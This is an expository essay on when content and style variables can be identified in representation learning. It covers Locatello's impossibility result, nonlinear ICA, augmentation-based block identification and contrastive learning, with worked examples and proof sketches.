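# Identifiability of content and style, and what it implies for robust classification

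## What are content and style, and what would it mean to find them?

A photograph of a teapot depends on the teapot's shape, and also on its colour, the lamp above it and the wall behind it. A program that recognises teapots should base its answer on the shape and give the same answer when the colour changes. Machine learning researchers use "content" for the hidden variables that stay fixed across the changes a classifier should ignore, and "style" for those that may change without changing the content. A camera records only pixels, in which shape and colour are mixed together, so a learning algorithm has to try to separate them. Identifiability theory is the mathematical study of which kinds of data, under which assumptions, are enough to determine what is content and what is style, and which leave this ambiguous however many images one collects.

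Content and style entered the study of adversarial examples through an argument about fragile features. An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a tiny, deliberate change that makes a classifier go wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such changes work because networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. In one experiment, they altered each training image slightly, until a standard network took it for some target class, and relabelled it with that class. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on these images did well on unmodified test images. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, gave the finding a causal reading, in which the fragile features are style, correlated with the label without causing it. If that is right,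 a classifier that uses only content should be harder to fool. But equating fragile features with style is uncertain, because Ilyas and colleagues define fragility by what a perturbation can do to a feature, without reference to what causes the label. Their account is also incomplete. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, point out that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots of one particular trained network and no predictive pattern in the data.

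### The model

We can write an observation as x = f(c, s), where x is the observed data, such as an image stored as a long list of pixel values, and c and s are lists of numbers that describe its content and style. The mixing function f turns c and s into x, much as rendering software turns a description of a scene into a picture. Statisticians call c and s latent variables because they shape the data but are not observed. The learner sees x but doesn't know c, s or f.

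von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, assume that f is smooth and invertible. Invertible means that no two settings of content and style produce the same image, so that each image holds enough information, in principle, to recover both. This is a strong assumption. Turn a mug so that its handle is out of sight behind it, and several slightly different rotations give the same picture.

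If content and style together comprise n numbers, the images that f can produce form an n-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside the far larger space of all pixel arrays. For one set of experiments, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered teapots, hares, dragons and other objects at 224 by 224 pixels. Each image has about 50,000 pixels, but the images lie on a manifold of only 11 dimensions. Almost all pixel arrays lie off the manifold, including television static and a rendered hare with a little random noise added to each pixel.

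An encoder g is a learned function that maps an observation to a representation, usually a much shorter list of numbers. Ideally, g would be the inverse of f. "Finding content" means training g, without observing c, so that a designated part of its output, ĉ, encodes the content.

Content and style can depend on each other. In the rendered images, hares take on hues close to those of the background and the spotlight, in imitation of the camouflage of Arctic hares, so the kind of animal influences its colour. A structural causal model expresses influences like this as one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its causes and some independent noise u:

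c := f_c(u_c)
 
s := f_s(c, u_s)

Content may appear in the equation for style, but style may not appear in the equation for content. A style intervention replaces the equation for s and leaves the equation for c alone, so a repainted hare is still a hare. If c depended on s, repainting would alter the content too, and we could not change style while holding content fixed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat data augmentation, an artificial edit such as a crop or a colour shift, as a style intervention. On this view, the edited image shows how the same content would have looked in a different style.

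### Three ways to draw the line

All of this assumes that someone has decided which changes a classifier should ignore. Researchers have made that decision in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues define content without using labels, as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged. An image and its augmented copy have latent variables (c, s) and (c̃, s̃), where c̃ always equals c and s̃ may differ from s. As they note, the choice of augmentations therefore determines the split between content and style. For example, colour is style if the augmentations include colour shifts and, other things equal, content if they don't.

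*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) defines content and style relative to the class label instead. "Core" features have the same distribution given the class in every domain, where a domain is a setting in which someone collects data. Style features are those whose distribution given the class can change between domains. Core features can still vary a good deal within a class.

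Zhang and colleagues define content and style by what causes the label. In their causal graph, content and style both cause the image, only content causes the label, and style is statistically independent of content. The camouflaged hares would violate that independence. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen instead make the label a cause of the image. Either choice can be appropriate. They note that the image comes first when a person labels an existing photograph, but the class comes first when a photographer sets out to take pictures of elephants.

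Elephants are also their example of how hard it is to separate content from style, since it is unclear whether grey is part of being an elephant or whether an elephant of another colour would still count as one. Suppose that the elephants in every available collection are grey and the horses brown, that annotators label by body shape alone, and that the augmentations include colour shifts. Colour is then style by the augmentation test, since the edits alter it, but core by the test of a stable distribution given the class. It looks like style by the causal test, because it has no influence on the annotators. But it also depends on the animal, which the graph of Zhang and colleagues does not allow, so strictly it fits neither category. Someone has to choose the augmentations, the domains or the labelling rule, because the images alone do not determine them.

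The choice has measurable consequences. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained small networks to tell horses from elephants on 1,850 images, including greyscale versions of 250 elephant photographs. A network trained normally misclassified 24% of test photographs in their natural colours. With the horses turned grey and the elephants reddish brown, its error rose to about 52%, no better than guessing. A second network, penalised for giving different predictions on two versions of the same elephant, had an error of around 30% in both tests. If a classifier will only see animals in their natural colours, treating colour as style therefore adds about six percentage points of error.

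### What counts as recovering content

Even if we settle where to draw the line between content and style, the data may not reveal which part of a representation is which. Two models, each consisting of a mixing function and a distribution for the latent variables, are observationally equivalent if they give the observed data exactly the same distribution. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) states that no data-driven procedure can tell such models apart. Collecting more data doesn't help, because even an infinite sample reveals only the distribution of the observed data, which is the same under both models.

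Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If we measure the teapot's height in inches instead of centimetres and adjust f to match, the model produces the same images. Theorists therefore state identifiability "up to" a class of transformations, as Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) do in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. A model is identifiable up to that class if every observationally equivalent model that satisfies the same assumptions differs from it only by a transformation in the class. If the goal is to separate colour from shape, the class can include changes of units but not transformations that mix some of the colour into the shape.

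Equivalence also depends on what the learner observes. If each image comes with a class label, equivalent models must give the same distribution of images within every class, which is the definition in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025). If the data are paired views, two observations that share content but may differ in style, equivalent models must give the same joint distribution of the pair. Richer observations rule out more models, so pairs can isolate content where single images cannot.

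Agreement between training runs does not show that a model has recovered content. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation statistically identifiable if retraining yields the same one up to a simple transformation, such as a rotation, and structurally identifiable if it matches some hidden part of the process behind the data. Recovering content requires structural identifiability, since a network can encode colour in the same way on every run without recovering shape.

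An encoder's output can contain all the information about the content without matching it coordinate by coordinate. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) gives an example in which the content is the horizontal position a and the vertical position b of a small figure on a screen. One encoder outputs (a, b) and another outputs (a + b, a − b). When the figure is at (3, 1), the second encoder outputs (4, 2). Half the sum and half the difference of those numbers are 3 and 1, so no information is lost. But when the figure moves one step to the right, (4, 2) becomes (5, 3). Both coordinates change, and neither stands for horizontal position.

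Both encoders block-identify the content. In the definition of von Kügelgen and colleagues, this means that ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h, so that ĉ contains all the information about content and nothing else. An output of (a, b + hue) would fail because style leaks in, and (a, a) would fail because the vertical position is gone. Only the encoder that outputs (a, b) also component-identifies the content. For that, each learned coordinate has to correspond to a single true variable, a condition that *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) expresses as

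ĉ_j = h_j(c_π(j)),

where π reorders the variables and each h_j is an invertible function of one number.

A classifier needs only the block. If a rule k predicts the label from the true content, then k(h⁻¹(ĉ)), which first undoes h and then applies k, makes the same prediction on every input and so has the same error. Smith likewise notes that invertible mixing leaves prediction from the whole vector unchanged. But the definition does not guarantee that h is easy to undo, and a simple classifier with few labelled examples could struggle if h is very complicated. In a synthetic test with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that linear regression predicted the content from the learned block with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). This is encouraging, though it is a toy setting.

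Component identification matters more to people who want to change one thing in a representation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) mentions steering groups of features and manipulating the slots that represent objects. Block identification alone does not guarantee that such an edit has the same meaning in two learned models.

### Robust risk

Whether a content-only classifier, one whose output depends on the input only through its content, is worth having depends on how one scores it. The usual score is risk, the expected loss on data from a single distribution. Robust risk is the largest expected loss over a stated set 𝓕 of test distributions. For a classifier k and a loss ℓ it is

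R(k) = sup over F in 𝓕 of E_F[ℓ(y, k(x))].

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen give an example in which a classifier's robust risk is much higher than its risk on the original distribution. They trained a network to detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces, after compressing the photographs of people with glasses to lower their image quality slightly. The difference is barely visible to a person. The network misclassified 2% of new photographs with the same pattern, but 65% when the researchers compressed the photographs of people without glasses instead. If each mistake counts as a loss of one, the first figure is the network's risk on the original distribution and the second is its robust risk over the two distributions.

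The meaning of a robust risk depends on the set over which it is computed. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use all the distributions that result from shifting style by up to some amount, measured against the natural variation of style in the training data, and they also consider the limit of unbounded shifts. Work on adversarial examples typically uses norm-bounded perturbations, which are all changes to the input, meaningful or not, whose size under a chosen norm is at most epsilon. Repainting an elephant changes only style but alters many pixels by a large amount, while a norm-bounded perturbation may be a faint pattern that no combination of content and style would produce. A classifier can therefore have a low robust risk over one of these sets and a high robust risk over the other.

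## Why can ordinary data not separate content from style?

A learner given single, unlabelled photographs, each drawn independently from the same distribution, can't determine which part of an image's description is content unless it also assumes something about how content and style produce the image. A simple case with one number for content and one for style shows why.

### Two models of the same images

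Suppose that content c and style s are independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1), and that each image is x = f(c, s). Define two new variables:

c′ = (c + s)/√2

s′ = (c − s)/√2

The pair (c, s) is a point in the plane with probability density proportional to exp(−(c² + s²)/2), so the density depends only on the point's distance from the origin. c′ and s′ are the coordinates of the same point along axes rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating the axes doesn't change that distance, so c′ and s′ have the same joint density as c and s, and are also independent standard normal variables.

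We can also undo the change, since c = (c′ + s′)/√2 and s = (c′ − s′)/√2. So define a second mixing function,

f′(c′, s′) = f((c′ + s′)/√2, (c′ − s′)/√2).

The function f′ produces from c′ and s′ exactly the image that f produces from c and s. If f is smooth and invertible, so is f′. A model with c′ as its content is therefore observationally equivalent to the true model. Smith uses the same sums and differences for the position of a figure on a screen, but there both variables are content, so mixing them keeps the content block separate from style. Here one of the variables is style, so c′ depends partly on style.

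Suppose the label is the sign of c, and someone who believes the second model predicts it with the sign of c′. The lines c = 0 and c′ = 0 cross at the origin at an angle of 45 degrees. The two signs differ only in the two opposite 45-degree wedges between these lines, which together cover 90 of the 360 degrees. Every direction is equally likely, so the prediction is correct 75% of the time.

Then a style intervention adds 10 to s. The sum c + s is now negative in fewer than one case in a trillion, so c′ is almost always positive. The label is still positive half the time, so the sign of c′ agrees with it in only about 50% of cases. Smaller shifts also reduce agreement, to about 68% after a shift of 1 and 57% after a shift of 2. A classifier that used c itself would make no mistakes in any of these cases.

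Tilts other than 45 degrees also give models that fit the images equally well. After a tilt of θ degrees, the model's content agrees in sign with c in a fraction 1 − θ/180 of cases. At 90 degrees, the model has swapped content and style, and its "content" predicts the label no better than chance, even before any distribution shift.

### Why independence doesn't single out the truth

For linear mixtures, the bell curves are what prevent separation. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for recovering independent hidden variables from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) reviews the theory. If the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one hidden variable is Gaussian, the data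 determine the hidden variables up to their order, scale and sign. Tilted axes can be detected in that case. For example, let c and s be uniform between −1 and 1, so that the points fill a square. When c′ takes its largest value, the point is in a corner of the square and s′ has to be zero, so c′ and s′ are no longer independent.

Images are not linear mixtures of shape and colour, though, and this approach fails when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes the solution as "highly non-unique" when the data have no structure in time.

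The argument uses a construction that dates to Georges Darmois's work in the 1950s and applies to almost any data. Suppose each observation is a person's height and weight.

1. Replace the height by its percentile among all people, written as a number between 0 and 1. Percentiles are evenly spread, so this number, z₁, is uniform.
2. Replace the weight by its percentile among people of the same height. This number, z₂, is uniform too, and it is uniform at every height. Knowing someone's height therefore gives no information about z₂, and z₁ and z₂ are independent.
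3. If there is a third measurement, such as shoe size, replace it by its percentile among people of the same height and weight, and continue in this way to the last.

In symbols, each new variable is a conditional distribution function evaluated at the observation:

zᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If the data have a smooth, positive density, we can reverse every step. The first percentile determines the height, and the height and the second percentile determine the weight. So some invertible mixing function turns independent uniform variables into the data, whatever process actually produced the data.

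But we could have started with weight, which gives another pair of independent uniform variables. In general, neither pair is a relabelling of the other. Whichever measurement we start with becomes one of the "hidden" variables, up to a change of units. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this consequence absurd. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) makes the same objection, that if independence is the only requirement, any observed variable could count as an independent component.

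In a small example, the recipe can return either the true factors or a false answer. Suppose c and s are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we observe x₁ = c + s and x₂ = s. If we start the recipe from x₂, we recover s and c. If we start from x₁, we get a different answer. Take an observation with c = 0.2 and s = 0.4. Its sum is 0.6, and 18% of all sums are smaller, so the first coordinate is 0.18. Among observations with this sum, s is uniform between 0 and 0.6, so 0.4 lies two thirds of the way up and the second coordinate is 0.67. The recipe therefore returns (0.18, 0.67) instead of (0.2, 0.4). Across the whole dataset, the coordinates of each answer are uniform and independent, but both coordinates of the second answer mix content with style. Linear ICA would reject the second answer because that answer requires a nonlinear mixing function, but a learner that allows any smooth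 mixing function has no such reason to reject it.

Ordinary data still can't separate content from style even though an image has far more pixels than hidden variables. The recipe works on any n numbers that locate an image on the n-dimensional data manifold, such as the output of an invertible encoder.

Dropping the requirement that the hidden variables be independent, as the model of content and style does when it lets an animal's kind influence its colour, makes the ambiguity larger. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) give a trivial case in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. If the hidden variables may depend on each other in any way, a model can take the data themselves as the hidden variables, with a mixing function that leaves them unchanged. Such a model fits the data perfectly without explaining them.

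### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

In the late 2010s, many researchers tried to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images, in which a change to one true factor changes one learned coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the data alone can't support this. Let z be a vector of two or more independent variables with a density. Their theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions T, from the possible values of z to the same set, such that

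- T(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- every coordinate of T(z) depends on every coordinate of z: ∂Tᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere, for all i and j.

The proof is the tilted-axes example in disguise. First replace each variable by its percentile, which makes it uniform, and then replace the percentile by the value that has the same percentile in a standard normal distribution. Call the two steps together N. The vector N(z) is a set of independent standard normal variables, so an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) leaves its distribution unchanged. Choose an A without a zero anywhere, and then undo the first two steps:

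T(z) = N⁻¹(A N(z))

The result has the same distribution as z. By the chain rule, ∂Tᵢ/∂zⱼ is Aᵢⱼ multiplied by factors that are almost never zero, so if A has no zero entries, every coordinate of T(z) depends on every coordinate of z. A can be the reflection I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector. Locatello and colleagues give a range of vectors v for which this A has no zeros, and each yields a different T.

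Suppose a method finds a representation that matches z perfectly. A second model, with T(z) as its hidden variables and a mixing function that first undoes T, produces the same distribution of images. If the second model is the true one, the same representation is completely entangled. The method uses only the images, so it must fail for at least one of the two models.

When the matrix A has no zeros, every coordinate contains some style, so even block identification fails. The content block would stay intact if A mixed content variables only with each other. The theorem covers only independent hidden variables. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones, which seems right because dependence allows much more freedom.

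The theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible generating process. Real images may come from a process with special structure, and a method whose inductive bias, or built-in preference for certain solutions, matches that structure might then separate content from style.

### Did the methods of the time have the right bias?

Locatello and colleagues tested this on six variants of the variational autoencoder, or VAE. A VAE has an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them. Training pushes those numbers towards independent normal distributions. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that normal distributions are theoretically an unlucky choice, since normal variables are the ones that even linear ICA can't separate.

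The study combined the six methods with six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets of simple images, for a total of more than 12,000 trained models. A random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. The datasets included drawings of plain shapes, rendered cars and photographed toys. The true factors were known for these images, so the researchers could score how well each model had separated them.

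On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a poor setting with a lucky seed beat a good setting with an unlucky one.

Locatello and colleagues also found no way to identify the runs that happened to disentangle the factors well without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and other scores computed without labels showed no clear relation to disentanglement. They also took the settings that did best on one dataset and used them on another. When they used the same measure of disentanglement on both, the transferred settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59% of trials, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

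We would expect these results if the training objective did not determine the answer and chance factors in training did. But the evidence covers only small networks of one architecture on toy images, and it dates from 2019.

Researchers have since learned more about why VAEs sometimes succeed. For each image, the encoder of a standard VAE outputs a small normal distribution whose axes line up with the learned coordinates. Simon and colleagues, building on earlier proofs, argue that this alignment pushes the decoder towards a geometry in which small changes to different coordinates alter the image in perpendicular directions. To test this, they replaced the aligned distribution with a more flexible one while keeping the pressure towards independence. On a standard score of disentanglement, where 1 is perfect, the average fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on one of the datasets from the 2019 study and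 from 0.53 to 0.18 on another. Four other scores also fell.

I take this to mean that independence alone never explained the results, but the more flexible distribution may have changed training in other ways too. The results also still depend heavily on the seed. On the second dataset, the standard VAE's score of 0.53 had a standard deviation of 0.30 over ten seeds.

### What escapes the result

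The impossibility applies to a flexible mixing function and independent draws from a single distribution, and changing either of these can remove it.

- **Restrictions on the mixing function** help because a false model often needs a stranger mixing function than the true one, as the curved solution for c + s did.
- **Auxiliary variables**, such as a record of the conditions under which someone took each measurement, help if they change the distributions of the hidden variables, since a false model then has to keep its variables independent under every condition.
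- **Time structure** does similar work in recordings and videos, where the hidden variables depend on their own past or their distributions drift.
- **Several views** of the same content show directly what stays fixed while style changes, which is the route that von Kügelgen and colleagues take.

An auxiliary variable, such as the time of day, can help rule out the tilted axes. Suppose c always has variance 1, while s has variance 1 by day and 4 by night, and we know when each image was taken. By day c′ and s′ are independent, as before. By night their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so a learner that requires independence at both times can reject them. Ruling out every nonlinear mixture requires more variation than this, or a further assumption. For instance, *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) uses as auxiliary information some hidden variables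 that the learner can observe, but it also requires the mixing function to preserve volume, which the paper describes as quite strict.

Simon and colleagues' own theorem is a recent example of a restriction that suffices without any auxiliary information. They turn the geometry that VAEs seem to favour into an assumption:

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j

Under this condition, a small change to one hidden variable moves the image at right angles to a small change in any other. A further technical condition limits how these directions may turn when several variables change at once. If the hidden variables are also independent and at most one is Gaussian, the data component-identify them. The limit on Gaussians is needed because both the true model and the tilted one in the tilted-axes example satisfy the perpendicularity condition when f simply displays c and s as two numbers.

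Their second result allows the variables to depend on each other, provided each varies over a bounded range and every combination of values can occur. A collection in which all elephants are grey would violate the second condition. In synthetic tests with three, six and nine hidden variables, networks without the constraint fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the variables, while networks with it often recovered them almost perfectly.

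Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It seems to me more like the explicit inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues asked for. Whether photographs satisfy this assumption is an open question. Turning a white teapot slightly red and turning the lamp above it slightly red change many of the same pixels in much the same way, so the two changes are far from perpendicular. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) gives a family of alternative conditions on how factors act on the observations, including sparse effects, that identify groups of variables even when the mixing isn't invertible.

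Component identification also does not determine the order of the variables. A learner that recovers shape and colour as two separate coordinates still needs more information to decide which one is content.

### What labels change

Labels can supply that information, and in the first example they also break the symmetry between c and c′. The label is the sign of c, which in the tilted model is the sign of c′ + s′, so in that model it depends on style as well as content. If we assume that only content determines the label, we can reject the tilted model. The best possible prediction from c′ alone is also less accurate, at 75% compared with 100% for c.

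However, the labels give only the sign of c, so they don't identify c. We can think of the points with positive c as liquid in a closed container. We can stir the liquid without changing its density anywhere or letting any of it cross the line c = 0. The stirred coordinates fit the images and the labels exactly, although the new content depends partly on style. A classifier that uses only the sign would still be right after any shift in style, but a later task that needed the exact value of c could go wrong.

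Labels don't help separate content from style when style predicts them equally well. Suppose c and s have the same sign in every training image, as in a collection where all elephants are grey and all horses brown. Their sum then has that sign too, so c, s and c′ all predict every label correctly, both in training and on new images from the same source. If we add 10 to s, the classifier that uses c is still always right, but the other two fall to about 50%. We can't tell from more labels of the same kind which classifier uses content, so any learner may choose one that fails on images where content and style disagree.

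In principle, a few training images in which content and style disagree would be enough to tell them apart. If they disagreed in 1% of the images, the sign of c would still predict the label correctly every time, and the sign of s only 99% of the time. But a learning algorithm can easily miss a difference of one percentage point when the dataset is finite and some labels are wrong.

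## How do paired augmented views isolate content?

When content and style are perfectly correlated across the training images, augmentation can break the correlation. Recolouring a photograph of a grey elephant gives the learner two images of the same animal in different hues. A representation of content should be the same for both.

The model with tilted axes fitted single images perfectly, but it fails this comparison. Suppose an image has c = 1 and s = 0, and the augmentation changes s to 2. The false content c′ = (c + s)/√2 then rises from 0.71 to 2.12, although the animal is the same. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such comparisons rule out every model that mixes style into content, including nonlinear ones.

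### How a pair arises

To generate a pair, the model renders a first view x = f(c, s) as before. It then picks a random set A of style variables and gives them new values, which may depend on the old ones. Everything else is an exact copy, and the same mixing function renders the second view:

x̃ = f(c, s̃)

A pair need not differ in every style variable, which is realistic because a colour shift, for example, doesn't change an object's position. Engineers usually compare two augmented copies of an image instead of the original and one copy. The theorems also cover this case, and von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that it works better because the two views differ in more ways. If each copy independently has a 75% chance of changing a given style variable, at least one will change it about 94% of the time.

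Earlier theories of paired views mostly assumed that the hidden variables were independent and that any of them might change between views. Here content never changes, and style can depend on it. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) points out that the user also designs the augmentation that keeps content fixed. Someone who pairs two existing recordings, such as a video and its soundtrack, has to argue that they share the right content.

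### The linear case

Suppose that there is one content variable and one style variable, and that the encoder's output is g = a·c + b·s. The alignment loss is the expected squared distance between the representations of two paired views. Both views have the same c, so the content terms cancel:

E[(g(x) − g(x̃))²] = b² · E[(s − s̃)²]

If the augmentation changes style at all, this loss is zero only when b = 0. The formula does not include the correlation between c and s, so a dataset in which most elephants are grey is no harder than any other.

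Setting a = b = 0 also gives a loss of zero, but the encoder then outputs the same number for every image, a failure known as collapse. To prevent it, the objective can reward entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. If b = 0 and c is normal with variance 1, the entropy is ½ log(2πe·a²), which falls to minus infinity as a approaches zero, so rewarding entropy rules out collapse. But the entropy also grows without limit as a increases, so something has to restrict the scale of the output.

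One way to rule out a constant output is to fix the output's variance at 1. If the output is ac + bs, where content c and style s are independent with variance 1, this means a² + b² = 1. If the second view keeps the same content but has a freshly drawn style, the mean squared change in style is 2, so the alignment loss is 2b². An encoder that outputs only style has a loss of 2, and an equal mix of content and style, a = b = 1/√2, has a loss of 1. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when a = ±1 and b = 0, so the output is the content up to its sign.

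The encoder can still retain style information when two style variables always change together. Suppose every augmentation raises brightness s₁ and saturation s₂ by the same amount. The difference s₁ − s₂ then never changes, so the encoder can include it without increasing the alignment loss. For a vector of style weights b, this loss is bᵀΣb, where Σ is the matrix of average products of the changes in style. Minimizing it forces b = 0 only if no weighted combination of the style variables stays the same within every pair.

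Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, use this condition for a method described below, and note that no single pair has to meet it. Some pairs can vary the lighting and others the viewpoint. They also show that when alignment is imperfect, with a loss of at most ε, the overall size of the style weights is at most √(ε/μ), provided the mean squared change in style is at least μ in every direction. With a loss of 0.01, this bound is 0.1 if μ is 1, but it rises to 1 if μ is 0.01, which is too loose to be useful. A small alignment loss is therefore weak evidence against leakage of any style that the augmentations barely change.

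### What the assumptions are for

Nonlinear encoders have many more ways to hide style in their output, so the general result needs stronger assumptions than the linear one.

The mixing function must be smooth and have a smooth inverse. The inverse ensures that each image determines its content, and the proof uses derivatives, which require smoothness, to detect any dependence on style.

The joint density of content and style must be positive almost everywhere, so every combination of the two must be possible. For example, hares may match their background most of the time, but some must not match it. If some combinations never occurred, an encoder could depend on style for those combinations without affecting the loss.

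Every style variable must have some chance of changing between views. A watermark that no augmentation changes is the same in both views of every pair, so it is content under the augmentation-based definition, even if the user intended it to be style.

The changes must also include small ones of varying size. Formally, if A is the set of changing variables, the density of their new values must be positive throughout some neighbourhood of the old values. If an augmentation rotated images only by multiples of 90 degrees, an encoder could record an object's angle modulo 90 degrees, which is the same in both views, and still be perfectly aligned. The assumption also excludes the case where brightness and saturation always move together, because their new values would lie on a line rather than fill a neighbourhood.

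Finally, learning requires knowing the number of content variables. It doesn't require labels or knowing the distribution of the hidden variables.

### Three theorems

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that three kinds of learning block-identify content under these assumptions.

One way to isolate content is to fit a complete generative model to the pairs, with its own mixing function, distribution of hidden variables and process for changing style. If the fitted model satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the joint distribution of the pairs exactly, the inverse of its mixing function recovers the content block. This works because the model's content is the same in both views of every pair it generates. Since real pairs have the same distribution, the content recovered from them must also be the same in both views. In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues considered this approach hard to apply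 to complex images because generative models did not scale well to them.

Another is to train an invertible encoder with as many outputs as there are hidden variables, n in total. Call the number of content variables n_c. The encoder minimises the alignment loss on its first n_c outputs only:

L(g) = E‖g(x)₁:ₙ_c − g(x̃)₁:ₙ_c‖²

An invertible encoder can't collapse, so it needs no entropy term. There are only as many outputs outside the aligned block as there are style variables, so those outputs can't hold both style and leftover content, and all the content has to go into the aligned block. Some networks are invertible by construction, but this restricts their architecture a good deal, and most self-supervised methods don't use them.

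The third theorem drops that restriction and is the closest to common practice. The encoder can be any smooth function from images to n_c numbers between 0 and 1, and it minimises

L(g) = E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where H is the entropy of the outputs. Every encoder that reaches the minimum block-identifies the content.

### The proof of the third theorem

The proof first shows that a perfect solution exists. The loss can't go below zero, because the alignment term is never negative and neither is −H, since the highest entropy of any distribution on the unit cube is zero, reached by the uniform distribution. We can reach zero loss by inverting f, discarding the style, and using the Darmois recipe to replace the content variables with percentiles. The result is the same in both views and uniform on the cube.

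Any other minimiser must therefore also make both terms of the loss zero. If h(c, s) is the encoder's output as a function of the hidden variables, then h(c, s) = h(c, s̃) with probability one, and the outputs are uniformly distributed.

Suppose that h depends on a style variable, such as hue. At some point, the derivative of one of its outputs with respect to hue is nonzero. Because h is smooth, this output either rises or falls steadily as hue moves through a small interval around that point. Two views of the same content therefore have different representations if one has a hue in the lower half of the interval, the other has a hue in the upper half, and all other style variables are equal. Since h is continuous, the representations still differ if we alter the content and style values slightly, so alignment fails for a whole region of pairs.

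The assumptions about density and style changes ensure that pairs fall into this region with positive probability. Because the model copies some variables exactly, the possible pairs fill only a thin slice of the space of all content and style values, and the proof has to establish positive probability within that slice. This positive probability makes the expected squared distance greater than zero, which contradicts perfect alignment, so h cannot depend on style.

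We still need to show that h keeps all the content. With one content variable, h could lose content by rising and then falling, so that two different contents share an output. At the turning point, h has zero slope and squeezes nearby contents into a tiny range of outputs, which makes the output density infinite there. The square of a standard normal variable has infinite density at zero for the same reason. But h's outputs are uniformly distributed, so their density is finite everywhere and h can't have a turning point.

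For several content variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues rely on a proposition from *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021). Under the version they use, a differentiable map between spaces without holes or boundaries must be invertible if it turns one finite, positive density into another.

This step is less secure than the rest because it depends heavily on smoothness, even with one variable. Suppose c is uniform between 0 and 1, and let h be 2c up to one half and 2 − 2c beyond it. The outputs are uniform and contain no style, but contents of 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.4. The theorem excludes this encoder only because of the sharp corner at one half. Rounding off the corner reduces entropy very little, so a smooth encoder can get arbitrarily close to the minimum and still give almost every content the same output as another. Many neural networks are piecewise linear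 and could represent the corner exactly.

With two or more content variables, the proposition seems to need a further condition, because a smooth map can be invertible near every point and still send different points to the same output. The complex error function is an example. Its derivative is never zero and it reaches every point of the plane, but it equals zero both at 0 and near 1.45 + 1.88i. If the density of the content falls off fast enough, the outputs also have a finite, positive density, which a further invertible map can make uniform. Requiring the output to approach the edge of the cube whenever content approaches the edge of its range would exclude such cases. There seems to be no published correction. The gap affects only whether the representation keeps all the content, because the argument against style leakage doesn't use the proposition.

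### From entropy to contrastive learning

Practitioners rarely compute the entropy of a representation directly. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR, a widely used way to train image encoders without labels, instead minimise a loss called InfoNCE. The method takes K images, makes two views of each, and trains the encoder so that a view's representation is closer to that of its partner than to those of the other images. With squared distance as the measure of closeness, the loss for image i is

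‖g(xᵢ) − g(x̃ᵢ)‖² + log Σⱼ exp(−‖g(xᵢ) − g(x̃ⱼ)‖²),

where j runs over all K images.

The squared distance in front, averaged over images, is the alignment loss. The sum inside the logarithm is large if many other images have representations near g(xᵢ), so dividing it by K estimates the density of representations around that point, up to a constant factor. Entropy is minus the average logarithm of density, so the second term estimates −H plus a constant. InfoNCE therefore approximates the objective of the third theorem when K is very large. On this basis, von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that contrastive learning isolates content in the limit of infinitely many comparison images.

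The match is not exact even in that limit. The exponential function counts every representation within a certain distance, so the loss measures a blurred version of the density. A setting called the temperature determines the width of the blur. If some of the content varies over a distance smaller than that width, the loss does little to make the encoder spread it out.

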